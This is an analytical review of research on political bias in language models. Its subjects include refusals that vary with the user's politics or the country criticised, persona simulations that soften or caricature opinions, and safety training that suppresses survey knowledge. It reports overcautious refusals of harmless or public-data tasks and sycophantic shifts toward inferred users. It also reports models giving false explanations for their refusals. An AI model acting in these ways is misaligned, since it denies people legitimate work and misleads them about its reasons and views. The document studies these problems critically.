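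All six systems accommodated users' views on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they could take sides. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every user, as they would under consistent standards of accuracy and harm. The differences appeared on contested subjects. For example, Claude answered questions about abortion more readily when the user was strongly conservative. A developer could reasonably decide that abortion is too sensitive for a chatbot to take a position on, but it is hard to see why the subject would be less sensitive with a very conservative user.

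Average scores can hide such patterns. If a system stopped answering the 20 users who used to get its most left-wing answers and the 20 who got its most right-wing ones, its average position might not change. In Timoneda's comparison of Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, the treatment of liberals changed while the average position stayed flat.

Princeton researchers had 160 Americans in five states ask ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, CITP Blog, 2026). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale, the average difference between a memory-on answer and a memory-off answer was only about 0.1 points larger than the difference between two memory-off answers.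 ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

These results suggest that people who use ChatGPT normally see far smaller differences than test personas who announce their politics. But the results are preliminary, and they measure slant, while the 2024 study measured refusals, so they don't prove that the older problem has gone away.

Matched pairs have a related problem, because partisan wording hints at who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, models shifted much further for a conservative asker than for a progressive one, and those already furthest left moved least for a progressive (a correlation of −0.79). If a right-coded request sounds like it comes from a conservative, the model may help more willingly than if a neutral researcher asked for the same argument. The pair would then understate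 the model's resistance to the position itself. Testers can reduce this problem by writing both requests in the same neutral voice.

### Criticism of governments

Some of the largest gaps have no obvious left-right direction. In the Oversight Board's test of flyers and poems, ten models refused an average of 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of those about countries with restrictive ones. The refusals shield leaders as ideologically different as China's Communist leader and the Saudi crown prince. Timoneda cites a similar finding about Google's chatbot, which refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19 percent of those asked in English.

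Harm avoidance is a serious defence of this gap. Handing out a flyer against the king is far more dangerous in Thailand than in Britain, and when models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited safety or legal risks. But the Board sent its requests from Australia, where the flyer is legal. Some models also claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board rightly warns that a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it refused, but the false explanations mean that a user can't tell a safety rule from a government's censorship by asking the model.

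The gap also depends on the task. When the Board asked for opinions about governments rather than for flyers and poems, refusal rates didn't differ significantly between the two groups of countries. The test used few prompts, and the Board says it can't determine whether training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions caused the difference.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, proposed separating safety refusals from censorship by removing the political content from a request. They took prompts based on censored tweets and on subjects sensitive in China, had GPT-4o extract the topics, and put them into a plain question, "Can you answer questions about X?" They count a refusal of this question as censorship.

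Suppose a model refuses 40 percent of the original prompts and 10 percent of the plain questions. By that rule, its censorship rate is 10 percent. But Yadav and colleagues also write that a *fall* in refusals suggests censorship, because it shows that the model was reacting to the politics. On that reading, the 30-point fall is the evidence. These readings conflict when a model refuses none of the plain questions, because its censorship rate is then zero on the first reading, while all its refusals of the original prompts are evidence of censorship on the second.

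The first reading is safer. If a model won't even discuss a topic, it is hard to attribute the refusal to harm, because the model wasn't asked for anything harmful. A fall in refusals when a request is turned into a plain question is much weaker evidence, because the change removes the harm along with the politics. A model that refuses to write a leaflet urging people to burn down parliament, but agrees to answer questions about parliament, is following an ordinary rule against incitement.

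Yadav and colleagues' second version tries to avoid this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged and erasing the concept of politics from the model's internal representation of it, using harmful but non-political prompts for contrast. If refusals fell while the harm stayed the same, politics would be the likely cause of the refusals. But political content and harm often can't be separated. A call to attack a party's supporters is harmful partly because of its political content, and erasing that content may also erase the model's information about whom the call threatens.

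Swapping the politics would be a better test than removing it. A researcher could ask a model for two equally harsh flyers, one against a left-wing dictatorship and one against a right-wing dictatorship that punishes protesters just as severely. The researcher could then ask for two flyers urging arson against the same governments. A model that applied a safety rule consistently would refuse both calls for arson and treat the two harsh flyers alike. If a model wrote only one of the harsh flyers, the danger to protesters couldn't explain the difference.

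## Does the harm defence hold when a model voices someone else's opinion?

A chatbot that states as fact that immigrants commit most of the crime in a city, when they don't, makes a false claim, but if it gives the same sentence as a particular man's likely answer, its claim is about the man and may well be true. The tests of AI assistants mostly concern what a model tells users or writes for them. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a user wants to know what that person thinks, which changes what counts as an accurate answer and who could be hurt by it.

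### A false belief, correctly reported

Suppose a researcher simulates 100 restrictionists, and surveys show that 60 percent of such people believe the false claim about crime. A model trained to correct falsehoods makes 40 of those 60 say something truer, such as that immigrants commit some of the crime. The dataset now contains fewer false sentences about crime, but it puts belief in the claim at 20 percent instead of 60. An accuracy criterion should instead apply to the beliefs the model attributes to the people it simulates, which would rule out both softening and exaggerating them.

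An invented persona has no real opinion to compare with the one a model gives it. Researchers can only check whether real people who fit the persona's description hold that view as often as the simulated ones do.

Attribution is also easy to lose, because a preference dataset usually stores the persona's description separately from the first-person answer. If someone discards the descriptions, the reported opinions read as assertions.

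Models don't reliably distinguish between voicing someone else's opinion and endorsing it. In the example from Kang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 refused the survey question about closing polling stations on the grounds that answering "even hypothetically" could legitimise harmful ideas. One of the four options was "Never", so the refusal also withheld the answer that opposes voter suppression. That is a single example, but *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gives refusal rates for an abortion survey with 627 personas. Llama 3.1 8B refused for between 8.3 and 10.2 percent of the personas in each of three runs, while no other model refused for any. It had only been asked to choose an option from a list, yet some of its refusal messages said it couldn't promote abortion, and others objected to answer options that stigmatise people who have had one. The first objection would appeal to the right and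 the second to the left.

These refusals varied widely between personas. Llama refused at least once for 75 percent of personas whose race was listed as "Other", compared with 8.1 percent of white ones. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that adding a persona raised the average rate of needless refusals on harmless tasks, such as judging politeness, to 14.68 percent, again with large differences between personas. These results show that playing a role can trigger refusals, but they aren't broken down by party, so they don't show that one political side is refused more often.

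### The harms that remain

Attributing a text to someone else doesn't always make it safe. If a simulated extremist calls for arson at a named mosque, or explains how to do it, the text can cause harm no matter who is supposed to have written it. A developer has good reason to block such text in a dataset as well as in a chat. The restrictionist's ordinary opinions raise weaker concerns, and each calls for a different remedy.

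One worry is that simulated opinions could be used as propaganda. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that people could use simulated publics to test manipulative messages at scale, or present synthetic opinion as real. Kang and colleagues add disinformation and deception about identity. Softening one side's opinions does little to prevent these uses. A campaign that tests messages can target either side, and a softened sample passed off as a real poll would mislead the public more than a faithful one. Labelling synthetic data and limiting who can run large simulations would address the danger more directly, without changing the opinions any persona expresses.

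Later models may also learn abuse from the data. Training on a preference record makes a model write more text like the preferred answer. If the preferred answer calls immigrants parasites, and a developer trains on everyone's preferences together without the personas, the new model may insult immigrants even when nobody has asked for a restrictionist's opinion. This is the strongest reason to limit what goes into a dataset, because the harm comes from the data's normal use.

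A dataset of simulated opinions can also demean the people it is meant to represent. Kang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models flatten human diversity, reproduce stereotypes and exaggerate hostility between groups, particularly when simulating marginalised people. Harm rules usually protect the people a text describes, in this case immigrants. But if every simulated restrictionist rants, the welder also has a fair complaint, even though nobody insulted him directly.

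### Removing only the hostile wording

A narrower rule could address most of these worries. The model would keep the visa cut and the claim about crime, but replace "They're parasites" with a tag such as "insult about immigrants". A later model would have no abuse to copy, and a researcher could still see that the persona was hostile. If the false claim about crime matters, the dataset can correct it in a separate field, so that the restrictionist doesn't appear to have corrected himself.

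Such a rule would leave most text unchanged. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, an automatic classifier rated about 5 percent of real users' replies in political debates on X as toxic. The classifier may miss some hostile replies and wrongly flag some that are only blunt, but even if the true figure were three times as high, 85 percent of replies would need no change.

The rule has a drawback, since someone studying prejudice may need the exact words, but a project could keep those in a restricted copy. A cruel opinion in polite language is harder to handle. For example, a survey can ask whether a husband is ever justified in beating his wife. Picking "yes" from a list involves no hostile wording to remove and gives an abuser nothing he could use. If a model changes that answer to "no", the dataset no longer shows an attitude that people who want to protect wives need to know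 about.

The harm defence is weakest for multiple-choice answers, because the model writes nothing that anyone could circulate. It is stronger for free text, and strongest for text that would work as a threat or an instruction outside the dataset. A developer who accepts this should expect models to answer survey questions faithfully even if they sometimes edit a persona's speeches, but the evidence suggests that their survey answers are often unfaithful.

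### Playing a person or predicting one

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether aligned models give kinder and more socially approved answers than real people do. They gave models the demographic profiles of real respondents and 406 questions from four sources, including the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. The paper gives the number of models as 18, but its main table lists 23.

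For each question they ordered the *N* answer options from least to most benevolent. If *F*ᵢ is the share of simulated people choosing option *i*, and *G*ᵢ is the share of real people, the bias is

Σ (*i*/*N*)(*F*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ).

A score of zero means no overall shift. On a question with four options, moving one in four respondents up one option adds 0.0625 to the score. Li and colleagues found average biases close to this for harm aversion (0.066) and social desirability (0.059), the tendency to present oneself well. The average across all six question categories was 0.027, and one category showed almost no shift.

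The team then varied how three of the models approached the task. The bias was largest when a model answered as itself, smaller when it played the respondent, and smallest when it predicted which option the respondent would choose. Prediction most clearly attributes the opinion to someone else, so this suggests that asking models to predict answers instead of playing the respondent makes the data more faithful. But the predicted answers were still kinder than the real ones. If models softened only what they might seem to endorse, prediction should have removed the bias.

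In a harsher test, Li and colleagues rewrote the personas to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. A faithful simulation of such people should score well below the human average on kindness. The three models did score lower than usual on some categories, such as optimism about fairness, but the researchers report that none fell below the human average on social desirability, willingness to help others or harm aversion. The result for helping others is less secure, because one of the three, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already scored slightly below the human average in the main table, which used normal personas.

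The study measured kindness and didn't split its results by party, so applying them to politics is an inference, and benevolence isn't a left-wing trait. But if open borders is scored as the kinder answer to questions about immigration, the same shift would move the restrictionist further from his real position than it moves the expansionist, who has already chosen the kindest option available.

Li and colleagues also offer a correction. They ask the question again with a neutral persona, to find out what the model would say by default, and divide the persona's answer probabilities by the default ones raised to a power *α*:

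*P*\*(answer) ∝ *P*(answer | persona) / *P*(answer | neutral)^*α*.

Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the restrictionist a 30 percent chance of choosing a sharp cut in immigration and a neutral respondent a 10 percent chance. The restrictionist's chance rises to 56 percent with *α* at 0.5 and to 79 percent with *α* at 1. In tests, an *α* of about 0.5 brought the simulated answers close to the human ones, while an *α* of 1 sometimes overshot them.

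The correction needs no retraining, but it does need access to the model's probabilities. It amplifies whatever distinguishes the persona from the default, so setting it too high would replace a softened restrictionist with an exaggerated one. Researchers still need real survey answers to know how strong to make it.

### Opinions behind refusals

A model that won't state an opinion may not know what people think. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this with 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 as sensitive, such as those about acceptance of gay people and attitudes to domestic violence. Models with full alignment training refused 23.9 percent of the sensitive questions, compared with 12.4 percent of the harmless ones.

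When a model refused to answer, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the answer options just before it began writing. They scored how closely the average of these hidden answers matched the average in the real survey, where 1 is a perfect match. On sensitive questions, the hidden answers scored 0.718 and the freely given answers scored 0.690. The hidden answers were closer in 19 of the 23 models with alignment training. The researchers call this the "alignment veto", because training seems to block an opinion distribution the model already contains.

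The advantage is small, and it comes from comparing different sets of questions. The refused questions may have been easier to guess, for instance because nearly everyone in a country agrees about them. The advantage is also based on only 29 questions, and the difference in average scores disappeared when the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

Other evidence for suppression is stronger. Over three successive training stages of one large model, OLMo-32B, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3 to 18.6 to 35.7 percent, while the answers it did give became slightly more accurate. Adjusting the model's internal activity could also raise or lower refusals, and removing the refusal signal made the model give the answer it had withheld.

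The researchers classed 11 of the 29 questions as cases of suppression and 9, mostly on gender equality, as cases where models answered readily but wrongly. The other 9 caused no trouble. Asking models how an average person from the country would respond got them to give some of the suppressed answers, but couldn't correct the wrong ones. Asking them to play a person from that country made refusals more common.

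These refusals are hard to defend as harm avoidance, because the surveys were already public and answering with a number on a scale isn't insulting. The objection that a model shouldn't help to spread the news that most people in a country reject gay relationships would apply to the surveys too. However, the study doesn't directly cover the American left and right. Its sensitive questions are ones on which the surveyed countries often differ from Western opinion, rather than ones that divide two parties.

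In *The Neutral Mask*, the political scientist Wendy Tam studied a related question about American partisanship by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training. She used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. She then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and scored where each sentence fell along that direction. The scores spanned about 1.75 before alignment training and about 0.4 afterwards.

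When given a sentence to continue about what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the model before alignment training wrote in the think tank's voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. The aligned version called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The continuation of a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union, a group more popular on the left, changed in the same way. In both cases, the aligned model attributed the views to the group instead of asserting them. That is reasonable for an assistant, but a model simulating a user has to speak in that user's voice.

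Tam concludes that training hid the partisan structure without removing it. Five of the model's features that responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were inactive in the aligned version on all 84 prompts. When she artificially activated two of them, the earlier version produced partisan text, but the aligned version stayed balanced. In her previous work, however, steering the aligned version along the whole partisan direction did change its stance. The knowledge needed to voice either side therefore seems to be present but hard to reach by ordinary means.

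Tam studied one small model and picked out the five features by reading the tweets that activated them most. She also found the partisan direction in the aligned version, so we can't safely read the earlier version's scores as left or right. If her conclusion holds more widely, developers would only have to let simulations use what the model has already learned about restrictionists' views. The flattening affected both sides, which counts against the idea that alignment training silences only the right.

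### Which positions go missing

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured how far models will go when told to take extreme positions. They gave each model eight extreme political personas and had it write a short essay on each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated whether each essay agreed with the statement, and its ratings matched the researchers' about 90 percent of the time when simplified to agree or disagree. The abstract mentions 28 models, but the table covers 27.

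The share of the political map each model could reach, calculated from the results, ranged from 0.3 percent for Claude 2.1 to 67.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only eight models in the table covered more than half. Most models would write as an extreme left-wing libertarian, but most wouldn't or couldn't write as a right-wing libertarian or as an authoritarian of the left or right.

No single account neatly explains this pattern. Authoritarian positions often involve repression, so a harm rule could explain why they are missing on both the left and the right. Right-wing libertarians mainly want low taxes and a state that leaves people alone, which is much harder to see as harmful. A bias against the right would explain their absence, but not that of left-wing authoritarians. A definition of harm that includes cutting public services might explain all three absences, but that definition would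 itself favour one side on economic policy.

A developer evidently doesn't need to remove a model's political lean before the model can voice other people's opinions. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned clearly left when given no persona, yet with personas it covered more of the political map than any other model. Coverage has also grown between model generations, from 1.7 percent for Llama 2 to 50.6 percent for Llama 4, and from 23.6 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 62.5 percent for GPT-5 mini.

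Azzopardi and Moshfeghi can't tell whether a model was unwilling or unable to voice a position, and they don't identify which statements it had trouble with. A model might also fail to reach a corner of the political map because it gives the persona more mixed views than the test's designers imagined. The study's personas are extreme by design, so the restrictionist, who wants fewer visas but no dictatorship, may be easier to play.

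### Softening and caricature

Models also make the opposite mistake. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* simulated 1,186 real X users who took part in debates about the 2024 US election. Six models replied to the same posts as the real users, so the replies could be compared directly. In one condition, the model received only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In the other, it received the user's name, biography and 30 earlier tweets. A classifier labelled each reply as Republican, Democratic or neutral.

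With only the number, most models made Republicans sound less partisan than they were. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were Republican about 45 percent of the time with only the number and 95 percent with the tweets. The models also made neutral users sound more partisan than they were when given the tweets. DeepSeek's replies for these users were neutral 71 percent of the time with only the number and 13 percent with the tweets. Toxic replies were rare with only the number, but with the tweets, Google's models were toxic more often than the real users.

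The exaggeration extended to style. Only about 13 percent of the real tweets contained emojis and 4 percent contained hashtags, but Mistral used them in over 49 percent of its replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji, a marker of the left, nearly 20 times as often as real people did, and some partisan hashtags 10 to 15 times as often. The study concludes that models caricature both left-leaning and right-leaning users, but right-leaning users more. The size of that gap is less clear, since the difference in hashtags was slight and the rainbow emoji is a left-wing example.

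Some of the exaggeration may come from the set-up. The sample tweets were all about politics and the model had to reply according to its profile, so it could have treated politics as the user's whole personality. The simulations also covered single replies rather than conversations. But the change between conditions is still informative, because the same models understated Republican views when given little information and exaggerated them when given more. The safety training that kept toxic replies rare in the first condition didn't prevent them in the second.

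These errors can cancel out in an average. If 100 restrictionists all stand at 5 on a seven-point scale, and a model moves half of them to 3 and the other half to 7, the average is still 5. A researcher who checks only the average would miss that the model misplaced every person.

The three accounts of uneven suppression make different predictions about the two errors:

| Account | Softening | Caricature |
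|---|---|---|
| Bias against one side | Affects that side's policy preferences even in clean language | Possible, if the model has learned a contemptuous picture of that side |
| Side effect of neutral harm rules | Affects hostile wording, equally on both sides at equal severity | Should not occur, since it adds hostility |
| Value judgements inside "harm" | Affects policies the definition treats as harmful, however politely someone states them | No clear prediction |

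Harm avoidance alone doesn't easily explain the caricatures, because a model that avoids harm shouldn't make people sound nastier than they are. The caricatures don't establish bias either. A bias account that predicts both a softened restrictionist and a ranting one is hard to disprove, so critics should say in advance which error they expect and when. *Generative Exaggeration* offers a simpler explanation, which is that models overuse slogans and labels because those words are strong clues to the rest of a text. This would distort both sides, perhaps one more than the other if its slogans are more distinctive.

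Some shifts have nothing to do with harm. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) compared four kinds of persona, from bare demographic data to long descriptions written mostly by a model. The more the model wrote, the more the simulated people's opinions moved from traditional to progressive. They also became more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheap ordinary one, and the film *La La Land* over *Transformers*, though no harm rule would forbid preferring *Transformers*. The model seems to have invented people with progressive tastes and then accurately given the answers such people would give, so checking only the answers would miss the problem.

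### Training on the result

Distorted answers matter more if developers train later models on them. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of how political preferences pass from data into a model. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, they examined whether chatbots that attract different audiences would drift apart politically. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic feedback that was 90 percent Democratic and 10 percent Republican, and another copy on the reverse proportions.

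The feedback came from surveys by the Pew Research Center. For each of 500 questions, the model wrote eight answers, each giving one of the survey's options. A synthetic user then preferred an answer whose option was most popular in that user's party and rejected one whose option was least popular. The researchers tested the trained copies on 160 other questions that divide the parties.

| Model | Test questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
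|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These are averages over five runs. Some of the difference may be chance, because the researchers didn't train any pairs on identical mixtures for comparison. But the copy trained mainly on Democratic feedback gave the more Democratic answers on average in all fifteen runs, which chance is unlikely to explain. Qwen's copies also differed on whole subjects left out of the training, such as foreign policy. This effect was weaker and less consistent for the other two models. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on fewer than 4 percent of the questions.

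So the political mixture of synthetic feedback can change a model's answers to questions that weren't in the data. Sanitization could alter that mixture without anyone intending it. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of Democratic and Republican personas, and a third of the Republicans' preferences are softened into ones Democrats would share. The data would look as if 67 percent of the users were Democrats. Törnberg and colleagues didn't test this. Their feedback followed real survey figures, and a 90 to 10 split is far more lopsided than this example. A softened opinion might also often be too vague to belong to either party.

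Their method could introduce errors. A synthetic user could only choose among answers that the model had written, and the researchers dropped any that didn't clearly pick an option. If a model refused to write an answer for the restrictionist, this step would remove the refusal and record him as preferring the best remaining answer. The method also caricatures groups somewhat. If 55 percent of Republicans favour an option, every Republican synthetic user favours it, provided the model wrote it.

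One way to keep models from drifting apart is to train them all on everyone's feedback. In a single set of runs with a smaller Qwen model, two copies differed on 31.9 percent of questions when each learned only from its own audience, and on 3.8 percent when both learned from the whole population. But mixing the feedback would not correct sanitized data, because if the restrictionist's opinions had already been softened, every model would learn the same mistake.

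In a side experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on a balanced mixture of examples that each named the user's party, to test whether a model could learn to give each side its own answers. Mistral did so on 19 to 24 percent of the test questions, but Qwen on only 3 to 4 percent. This bears on the worry about abuse, because a developer can't assume that labelling preferences as the restrictionist's will stop a model from adopting them as its own, or from ignoring them.

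To keep model-written personas from being stereotypes, Singh and colleagues pick the preferred answer to each question at random from two viewpoints, then revise the persona to fit. With *N* questions, a persona could end up with any of 2^*N* combinations of preferences, including ones that no stereotype would suggest. This is a good safeguard against caricature, but it doesn't prevent softening, because a model still writes both viewpoints.

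Direct measurements of political softening in preference datasets are hard to find. The closest study, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025), examines what such datasets contain. It uses OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. In the preference data, classifiers labelled 4,205 documents as left-leaning and 941 as right-leaning, a ratio of 4.46 to 1. The ratio was 6.28 to 1 in the example conversations used to teach the model to follow instructions, but only between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in the initial training data of OLMo 3 and two other models. The real imbalance may be larger, because the classifiers missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

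Softening could produce this pattern. If a model turned "Cut visas by three quarters" into "review visa numbers", a classifier would probably label the result neutral, and the right-leaning count would fall. But the count would look the same if people had asked more questions on left-leaning subjects, or if the models that wrote the answers leaned left without suppressing anything. Only about 2 percent of the preference data leaned left or right. OLMo 3's positions on eight policy issues had a correlation of 0.93 with those in its preference data, but the correlation was already 0.91 or higher before the model was trained on any of that data.

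Researchers could measure softening in *PLURAL*, which starts from real people's survey answers. They could count how often the generated reply is milder or harsher than the original, for left-coded and right-coded answers of equal severity. Li and colleagues warn that later models could inherit the shift towards kinder answers, but they didn't train one to find out. The claim that sanitized opinions tilt the next generation of models is therefore an inference, drawn from evidence that simulated opinions are distorted and separate evidence that models learn from the political mix they are trained on.
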